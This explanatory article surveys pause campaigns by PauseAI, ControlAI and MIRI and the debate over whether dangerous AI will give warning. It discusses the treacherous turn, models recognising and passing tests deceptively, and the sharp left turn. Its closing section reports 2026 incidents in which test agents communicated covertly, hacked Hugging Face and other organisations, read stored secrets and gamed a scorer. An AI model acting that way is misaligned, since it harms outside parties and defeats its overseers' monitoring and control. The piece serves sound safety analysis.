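# Halting AI Development Before Danger Is Demonstrated: PauseAI, ControlAI, MIRI and Their Critics

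## Who calls for a halt, and what each group asks for

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaign for governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI by international agreement. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that surpasses human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, and the groups want development to stop before anyone can prove that one would be dangerous.

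The three groups give different reasons for not waiting until danger is demonstrated. MIRI (2024) explained in its communications strategy that it did not build demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour because the capabilities it feared most could not really appear in a demo, and "by the time they can, it will be too late". PauseAI's *About Us* calls for a pause "until we can prove it's safe", which requires developers to show safety rather than regulators to show harm. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, argues that no method exists to contain or control a superintelligent system.

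Some technical terms recur in the demands. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using huge amounts of data. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. The work that went into a model is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training, with each operation counted as one FLOP. PauseAI has proposed a limit of 10^25 FLOP. A chip that does a thousand trillion operations a second would need about three hundred years to reach that limit, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

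Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes two ways a failure of alignment could cause human extinction. AI systems might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from making rival systems, or people might die as a side effect of AI systems pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

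The rival view is that rules should tighten as evidence arrives. Its supporters generally expect warning shots, which are incidents or test results that fall short of catastrophe but show a danger clearly enough to justify action. A model copying itself out of its developer's data centre might be a warning shot. Supporters also tend to favour if-then commitments, which are promises or rules under which a developer adds safeguards or stops if a test shows that a model has a named dangerous capability.

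States could adopt the same logic. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, describes a treaty under which governments would pause AI once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, find its risks unacceptable. An earlier article, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, gives three reasons for waiting: many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, human-level AI may still be a long way off, and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. But it also grants that one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, so it argues that the treaty should be in place beforehand. Both camps therefore accept that the danger could arrive suddenly, but they disagree about whether the testers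 would recognise it in time.

### Two appeals in March 2023

The public campaign for a halt goes back to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which Elon Musk signed, called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a later commentary on such appeals, classes the letter as an outright call for prior restraint, meaning a stop imposed in advance. The commentary's author had thought the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it. The industry did not pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes.

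Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought the letter asked for too little. He responded the same month in TIME with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". According to MIRI's later summary, he thought the least that could work was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, backed by an international agreement strong enough to enforce it. Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

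Unlike Yudkowsky, FLI set a time limit on the halt it called for. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all sided with Yudkowsky on this point, even though PauseAI took its name from FLI's letter.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) says the name comes from the FLI letter and reports that FLI is now the group's largest funder. Meindertsma chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive.

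In its one-sentence public statement, PauseAI asks governments to sign a treaty that would stop developers from training the most capable general models until people know how to make such models safe and can hold them "under democratic control". Because of the second condition, proof that the models were safe would not end the pause if one company or country still controlled them.

Until September 2025, the sentence called the pause "temporary". PauseAI removed the word because some readers took it as a prediction that the safety condition would be met fairly soon. The group said its position had not changed, and its earlier proposal supports this, since PauseAI (2024) wrote that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. The proposal therefore allows for a permanent halt, although "pause" usually means a temporary one.

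The 2024 proposal also specifies more exactly what would stop. It covers general models that have more than 10^12 parameters, that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or that developers expect to outperform GPT-4. It excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, so a treaty on those terms would forbid new training even at levels the industry has already passed. PauseAI would permit training above these thresholds only if someone could guarantee safety. It adds that relying entirely on model evaluations, the tests on which if-then commitments depend, is not enough.

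PauseAI thinks the United States could and should act at once, but it also wants a treaty because it does not expect any company or country to stop alone for long. Its *Theory of Change* attributes this to how much each gains from being first. The group sees one shortcut, which is for Nvidia, TSMC or ASML to stop. Any one of them could halt the industry, because Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines.

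In their 2026 post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes describe a pause as the most direct means available of gaining time, and say they would back a better one if it emerged. They organise around a pause partly because they think a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation, founded and directed by Holly Elmore, and its demand is nearly the same. In *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile in her own words, she describes a treaty to pause frontier development until representative oversight is in place and further work can proceed safely. But PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, a decision debated on the LessWrong forum under the heading *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Elmore's *Pause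 World* lists questions that a pause would leave open, including whether alignment is possible at all, or whether AI must stay below some line forever, and on what principle anyone would draw that line.

### ControlAI

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 and is its chief executive. The group is a nonprofit company in the UK. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. It mainly tries to persuade lawmakers.

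PauseAI would stop the training of powerful models in general, whereas ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on creating superintelligent AI. ControlAI defines this as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The more common definition compares a system with people task by task. A system could meet that definition by beating every expert at every intellectual task, yet still be weaker than a state because it lacked money, machines or access. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Miotti has argued for a global ban on systems that can "outsmart and overpower humans", which covers both ideas.

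A ban on superintelligence may in practice be no narrower than a stop to frontier training, because a government that waited until a system was superintelligent would be enforcing the ban too late. The law has to apply earlier, to something an inspector can measure. Miotti had already taken this approach in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft he co-wrote that would set up a global moratorium on dangerous AI development by capping compute.

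The two texts also differ on duration. The 2023 paper discusses restricting what it calls "godlike" AI until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build and deploy it safely. ControlAI's current demand, as worded, has no end date or condition for lifting the ban.

### MIRI

MIRI, in Berkeley, California, is by far the oldest of the three. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He later came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which it worked on by various methods for most of the next two decades. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

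MIRI announced its shift to policy in a January 2024 strategy update, though its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, dates the shift to 2023. Its top priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity's understanding of such systems had changed drastically and their owners could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. Public communication would support that goal, and research would continue at a lower priority.

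Bourgon gives two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had gained some hope that governments might act. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which added to the pessimism. The hope came from the reception of Yudkowsky's article, from public warnings by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed. Bourgon had also attended a US Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Even so, Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely than any other plan he knew of.

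The argument depends more on the pessimism than on the hope, and the pessimism is a judgement about a research field, which nobody can measure directly. One reader objected in a comment on the update that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs such as Einstein's often look impossible until they happen. Someone replying from MIRI's side defended the premise but conceded that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, also dissented in a footnote. She thought research remained MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and she expected more from persuading laboratories and scientific advisers than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

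By May 2024 MIRI was using stronger language. Its communications strategy aims to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide", and MIRI added that it believed nothing less would prevent the destruction of humanity. It also made a smaller request, for an "off-switch", meaning that governments and laboratories should prepare the controls on computing hardware, and the procedures, that would let them stop dangerous development quickly if they later decided to. This is close to the position of those who support a conditional treaty, who also want the means to stop development in place before any decision to use them. MIRI, however, sees the off-switch as something to build while the political will for a shutdown is missing.

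In its December 2024 update, MIRI wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments worked together internationally to suspend frontier AI research.

MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and has repeatedly called a future without superintelligence a tragedy. Stewart speaks of braking "for a very long time", long enough to find a realistic way forward. According to the January update, the halt could be long because regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They think people should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Others at MIRI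 are more hopeful about alignment research. Barnett and Abeyta, who worked on the 2025 draft treaty, say more generally that the halt would last until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse.

### The 2025 statement, and the demands side by side

In October 2025 FLI published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, this time without a six-month limit. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, also signed. The Center for AI Safety,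 which had organised the one-sentence statement of 2023, described the signatories in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The statement's two conditions, one technical and one political, closely resemble PauseAI's, but the statement would ban superintelligence, as ControlAI would. The prohibition could not end until both conditions were met, though meeting them would not require it to end. The statement's central demand also leaves open where, short of superintelligence, development would have to stop. That vagueness probably made it easier for such different people to sign. The three groups' demands differ mainly in where development would have to stop and what would lift the ban.

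| Group | What it would stop | For how long | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | No fixed term; permanently if alignment proves unsolvable | Knowledge of how to build them safely, and democratic control over them |
| ControlAI | Creation of superintelligent AI by anyone, anywhere | No end date | No condition in the current demand |
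| MIRI | Frontier AI development worldwide | A very long time, though not forever | Drastically better understanding of such systems, and security against malicious or careless use |

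## Why advocates expect no clear warning before the danger

People who say there will be no warning can mean three things. The danger might give no visible sign until it is too late to act. Signs might appear, but informed people might disagree about what they mean. Or a sign might be clear and governments might still do nothing useful about it. Advocates of a halt often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

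*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a danger that gives no sign. Soares takes nearly the same view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky mainly argues that signs will appear and people will keep disputing them, though he also thinks it quite possible that outsiders will see almost nothing. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can.) Elmore also stresses ambiguity, writing in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that several warning shots have already failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argues that governments would waste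 even a clear warning, and Yudkowsky makes a similar argument.

### A system that behaves well until it is strong

In Bostrom's story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI, so engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, from real data, that smarter AI is safer AI. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on the technology. Then a research group builds a far more general system and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. The system cooperates, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. The researchers then let it out, and it turns on them.

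A weak AI system whose goals conflict with its makers' does best by cooperating, because they could otherwise shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough to win, the same goals favour attack. Bostrom calls this shift the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, a short forum summary of the idea, distinguishes the ability to take things by force from the ability to resist shutdown. The safety record in this scenario is accurate, but all of it comes from systems that were too weak to gain anything by turning on their makers.

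Bostrom warns against defining the treacherous turn too narrowly. A system might accept its own shutdown if it expected its makers to give the next one similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a way that misled the engineers into trusting their next design more. In another of his examples, the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do so by being helpful and making money, but later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The system had not been hiding this plan, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing beforehand. Better ways of detecting deception would therefore deal with only some treacherous turns.

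In its usual form, the argument assumes a lot about the system, which must have lasting goals that conflict with its makers', understand its situation well enough to see that cooperating serves those goals for now, and never reveal them during development. The sponsor example does not require long deception, but the system must come up with the harmful idea late, when it can either act on it immediately or hide it until it can. Bostrom shows that such a turn makes sense as a strategy, but how likely it is depends on what training produces.

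### What a passed test is worth

The same worry applies to the tests that if-then commitments rely on. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 out of 1,000 new models are dangerous and that a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time. A dangerous model might pass 90% of the time if it usually recognises the test and behaves well during it, but only 20% of the time if it usually fails to recognise the test.

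| | Dangerous models pass 90% of the time | Dangerous models pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 180 in 940, about 19% | 40 in 800, or 5% |
| Chance that a model that failed is dangerous | 20 in 60, about 33% | 160 in 200, or 80% |

In the first case, a pass lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 19%, so the developer learns almost nothing. In the second, a pass lowers it to 5%. A pass is informative only to the extent that safe and dangerous models pass at different rates.

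Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises the first test will probably recognise the second as well. If the results were independent, and a dangerous model had a 20% chance of passing each of two tests, passing both would leave only about a 1% chance that the model was dangerous.

Evaluation awareness also weakens the evidence from failures. In the first case, two thirds of the models that fail are safe ones that made a mistake, so a developer could reasonably dismiss a failure as a false alarm. A pass wouldn't settle a disagreement about how likely a model is to be dangerous either. Someone who believed beforehand that 1% of models are dangerous would still put the chance at about 1%, and someone who started at 20% would stay near 20%.

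### The first critical try

"AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, contains his best-known argument about testing. He argues that developers can experiment freely with systems too weak to kill everyone, and can learn a lot from them. At some level of capability, however, a failure of alignment would kill everyone, so nobody could correct the mistake and try again. In his view, developers must therefore succeed on their first attempt at that level, with methods they have tried only on weaker systems. This argument does not depend on a system deceiving anyone.

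He expects some problems to appear only then, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. One is overpowering its makers, a choice a system only really faces once it could succeed. He also makes a rough guess at how many problems would stay hidden. If alignment problems emerge one after another as systems get smarter, and deceiving the developers comes about halfway through, then around half the problems would first appear in systems that had already begun to deceive. Scientists usually find out how hard a problem is by failing at it, but he argues that the first serious failure here would leave nobody to learn from it.

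Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, applies to any group anywhere that builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Steven Adler's review of the book compares the engineering problem to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions before the craft arrives, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they had not anticipated those conditions perfectly. The comparison shows how tests can mislead, but engineers who lose a probe can build another. To show that there would be no second attempt with superintelligence, the book's argument also needs the premise that the first system to fail badly would be strong enough to prevent a recovery.

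*Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the book's online supplement, compares AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven craft later sent to land on the Moon did so. Air crash investigators understand crashes in similar detail. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI developers cannot explain a surprising behaviour so precisely. Engineers learn less from an accident when they can't find its cause, so even a visible AI failure might be a poor guide to building the next system.

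Reviewers have found gaps in the book's reasoning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says it never fully explains some of its premises, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues the claim in its title. The premise about warnings that most needs support is that the first dangerous system would differ substantially from the last safe one. If they differed only slightly, tests on the safe system would be a reasonable guide to the dangerous one.

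### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will carry over to fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He expects that its alignment will not carry over with them. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

He illustrates it with an invented company, OpenMind. Its engineers train their systems in video games and simulations and find them easy to direct. They teach the systems to accept shutdown and to answer moral questions correctly, and conclude that alignment was easier than people had feared. When one system then makes the turn, it can still reason accurately in the new fields, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to pursue if nobody switches the system off.

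According to Soares, abilities hold up better than goals because many kinds of training teach the same generally useful lessons about how to think well, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those its makers intended. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they served that end. Once people could reason about leaving descendants, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. Soares adds that the turn would not require recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped the other animals without redesigning their own brains.

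Soares admits that the argument is hard to test. He expects measures of alignment to keep improving before the turn and to create a false sense of security, so good results would not reassure him. He also thinks most of the evidence that could have warned people in advance is already available, so those who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems passing certain thresholds of ability with no such turn, though he cannot yet say which thresholds.

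Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same considerations. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the case that alignment generalizes further than capability does. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently the systems would work. A system that people supervise and correct as it learns is less like a species in the wild, which weakens the comparison with evolution. The reviewer was still mostly pessimistic.

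### How self-improvement would shorten the interval

Even if warning signs did come first, there might be little time to act on them. The usual reason given is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Suppose, for illustration, that when the first alarming sign appears, developers are still two years of research at the human pace away from a system nobody could control. If that work were divided into four equal parts, and the systems produced by each part doubled the speed of the next, the parts would take six months, three months, six weeks and about three weeks, or just over eleven months in total. If the first sign appeared only after AI had already made research eight times faster, the same work would take three months at most.

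Governments would not speed up in the same way. A commenter on Soares's post about warning shots wrote that activists consider six to ten years normal for a significant piece of legislation. Emergency measures can move faster, but only if someone has already prepared them.

The arithmetic assumes that only research takes time, but building new chip factories and running long experiments might hold progress back. It also assumes that the warning sign comes late. If the sign came when the danger was still ten years of human-paced research away, even a large speed-up would leave time to respond.

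### The gradualist reply

The fullest reply from someone who shares many of these fears is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote partly in answer to "AGI Ruin". Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, and he complains that Yudkowsky moves from saying they have only one critical try to saying they can't learn in this way. That is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems yield plenty of information. They disagree mainly about how much of it would still hold for a stronger system.

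Christiano expects much of it to hold, because he expects ability to grow gradually and training to continue as it grows, so no system has to make one big leap from safe tasks to dangerous ones. He writes that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards for reading a model's internal workings that they have yet to meet. He says they can study deception in advance too. He doesn't think the problems hidden by deception make the odds much worse, because researchers would be lost anyway if they didn't solve deception, and solving it would let them see the other problems and work on them.

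He also doubts that a system could conceal its abilities while it waited for its chance. Developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, so it would tend to weed out a model that held back. By the time any AI could design molecular machines, people would have seen other AIs do slightly less impressive things. This is a good reason to expect warning of what systems can do, but it gives less assurance about their goals, which a model could hide even while showing everything it can do.

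On self-improvement, Christiano agrees that the period between AI having a large effect on the world and transforming it beyond recognition will probably last years, with a real chance that it lasts only months. But he expects AI systems to improve at research gradually. Systems able to double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up alignment research, so even a short period might allow a lot of useful work. That depends on people being able to trust the AI's contributions, or at least check them. Christiano thinks they could, because checking research is usually much easier than producing it.

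Gradual progress also gives AI systems a chance to attempt deception and fail. One commenter on his post pointed out that they may try it before they are any good at it. The forum thread *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes what an adequate warning might look like, such as a model caught subverting security measures in a way that only an escape attempt would explain, which would show both ability and bad intent. The author doesn't claim that developers are likely to catch such a model, and worries that one this capable might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. The clearest kind of warning therefore requires a system strong enough to try something serious but too weak to succeed. Many systems may pass through that range if progress is slow, but possibly none if it is fast.

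Advocates answer that developers would patch such failures and carry on. A developer who catches a model lying can train it until it stops lying in the situations where it was caught. Yudkowsky expects such fixes to break in a much more capable system, and he warns that training a model against a lie detector partly teaches it to lie in ways the detector misses. In the table above, a patch that only hides the lying moves dangerous models from the right-hand column to the left, so they pass far more often and a pass is weaker evidence of safety. A patch that removed the cause of the lying would lower the share of models that are dangerous, but test results would improve by the same amount in either case.

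Developers can partly address this by keeping some tests out of training or by looking inside the model for the cause. The advocates' reply therefore weakens as developers understand the failure better. The reply shows that a run of successful patches wouldn't establish that the stronger system is safe, but it doesn't show that the system would be dangerous.

Christiano takes only limited comfort from this. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it. The commenter who thought early deception might be clumsy disagreed with both men, arguing that nobody can sell software to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. Such commercial pressure would work well against failures that customers notice, but would do nothing about a system that behaved well until the treacherous turn.

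### Smoke that people can argue about

Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay concerns warning signs that do appear. It begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person hides their worry while checking how the others react, and sees only other people hiding theirs. Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone heard it, so no one looks foolish for leaving.

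Yudkowsky predicts that no alarm will ever signal that AGI is near, and his first reason is that inventions have surprised even their inventors. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when an invention really was fifty years away, but he argues that it feels equally remote in both cases to someone who doesn't yet see how to do it.

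Yudkowsky also doubts that AI experts base their forecasts on any real model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel that had called AGI distant to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers. One said that systems would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading pronouns, on which they then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a new method had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which researchers put full automation 121 years away when asked one way and 44 years away when asked in a similar way. Commenters on the essay noted that the group that gave the later date had already answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their answer later, so the gap is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks.

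Milestones are also hard to interpret because a success may show only that narrow methods are enough for the task. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a computer could play superb chess by narrow methods. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, as better evidence of general progress, but he could not prove this to a sceptic. He expects every later milestone to be open to the same dispute.

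ChatGPT was an informative test of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, which treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as something people would see only once AGI had arrived. ChatGPT seemed smart to a great many people, and most did not conclude that AGI was here. An impressive sign therefore came earlier than he had allowed for, but people disagreed about what it meant, as he had predicted. Embarrassment probably holds people back less than it did before the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

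The historical cases have limits. Yudkowsky picked them knowing how they turned out, and a fuller survey of inventions might include many that experts saw coming. They also concern when a technology arrives, rather than whether people can see its dangers once it exists. Fermi's reactor surprised most physicists, but his team could still have noticed if it became dangerous and shut it down. Surprise about AGI's arrival would mean surprise about its danger only if the danger followed almost at once, which is again an assumption about speed.

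One commenter suggested that a field might agree on a somewhat arbitrary warning sign in advance and practise responding to it, since people obey fire alarms partly because of the drills they did at school. If-then commitments work on much the same principle. Yudkowsky had argued in the essay that nobody had made a convincing case for any particular sign, and that the next person to propose one would choose a different one.

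### Whether a clear warning would be enough

Soares uses the response to COVID to judge how governments would react to a warning shot from AI. His test case is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful to study it. Governments fund much of this work, and by his account it has only a handful of enthusiasts, so it should have been easy to stop after a pandemic that killed millions. Yet campaigners for a ban achieved almost nothing. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concludes that if governments could not handle the easier problem, nobody should count on them to handle AI after a warning shot.

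Commenters replied with cases where governments did act, such as the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K software bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Governments tackled some of these threats before any disaster. One commenter listed conditions that make action more likely, including a sudden harm, a danger to the decision-makers themselves and a response that is already available. A defender of Soares answered that aligning AGI is harder than any of these problems, so matching past successes would not be enough.

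COVID is also a doubtful example of a clear warning about laboratories, because nobody had established that laboratory research caused the pandemic. Governments that did nothing about gain-of-function work may have ignored a warning, or they may have been unsure there was one. The episode therefore supports the claim that warning signs are ambiguous at least as well as the claim that institutions fail when the signs are clear.

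Yudkowsky's version, which he calls the "law of continued failure", is more general. He argues that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers won't become careful when criminals steal a hundred million of those numbers. Aviation is an obvious counterexample because its investigators learn from each crash, as the book's supplement describes. But aviation regulators have powers and methods in place before a crash happens.

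Christiano largely shares the pessimism about governments. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of meeting a challenge like this, and COVID lowered his estimate. He also agrees that there may be no fire alarm. He can accept both points and still expect informative failures, because scientists can learn from a failure that governments ignore.

The claim about institutions is awkward for people who now want governments to stop AI, because officials who would not act on a clear warning seem unlikely to act on an argument alone. Soares drew that conclusion in 2022 and placed little hope in governments. The supplement to his and Yudkowsky's book is milder. On whether there will be warning shots, it says "Maybe" and advises that anyone who wants to make use of them must prepare now. Elmore similarly says that ChatGPT convinced her at once that she would live to see AI surpass human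 ability, but only because she had spent years working out what such a system would imply. Both accounts allow that a warning could still help, provided people have decided beforehand how to respond.

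## What tests and incidents up to 2026 show about warnings

The argument about warnings long rested on thought experiments and comparisons with other technologies. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during testing. These incidents are evidence of how early the warning signs came, how well people understood them and how they responded.

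### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could really do. It ran them as agents, which work through tasks in many steps using software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members to OpenAI's premises with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on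 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

Faults in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to solve. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

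People outside OpenAI did not understand this at first. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR corrected that account a month later, after six days on site and with access to over a thousand transcripts. Its investigators still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Nobody disputes what the agents did, but establishing why took far longer than the three-day attack.

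METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would examine whether an agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### The signs OpenAI had beforehand

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents break the same limits at least three times, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report.

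| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did | Timing relative to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not make the leaders who later handled the July outage aware of the board | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run using the message board | Let the run continue | Two weeks before |
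| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that someone had taken control of a shared software service | Took the service offline, closed known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July | Six days before |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving credentials | Began stopping the tests and investigating | Eight days after |

So the one organisation that could have stopped the tests had a warning weeks ahead. In the most telling case, the June alert, the responders on call knew that agents were using the message board to move through the network, but still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

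OpenAI's later analysis also found that, during one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and communicated without permission more often. Training sometimes rewarded the cheating, which probably made it more common. Christiano expected this kind of gradual build-up, although OpenAI identified it only in retrospect.

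OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but OpenAI had not been running it on these tests. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and its investigators had used hindsight to make the monitoring better at catching this sort of behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, a day's warning would be enough to stop a test, but a government could use it only to carry out measures it had already prepared.

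### Other breaches, and the Critical threshold

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

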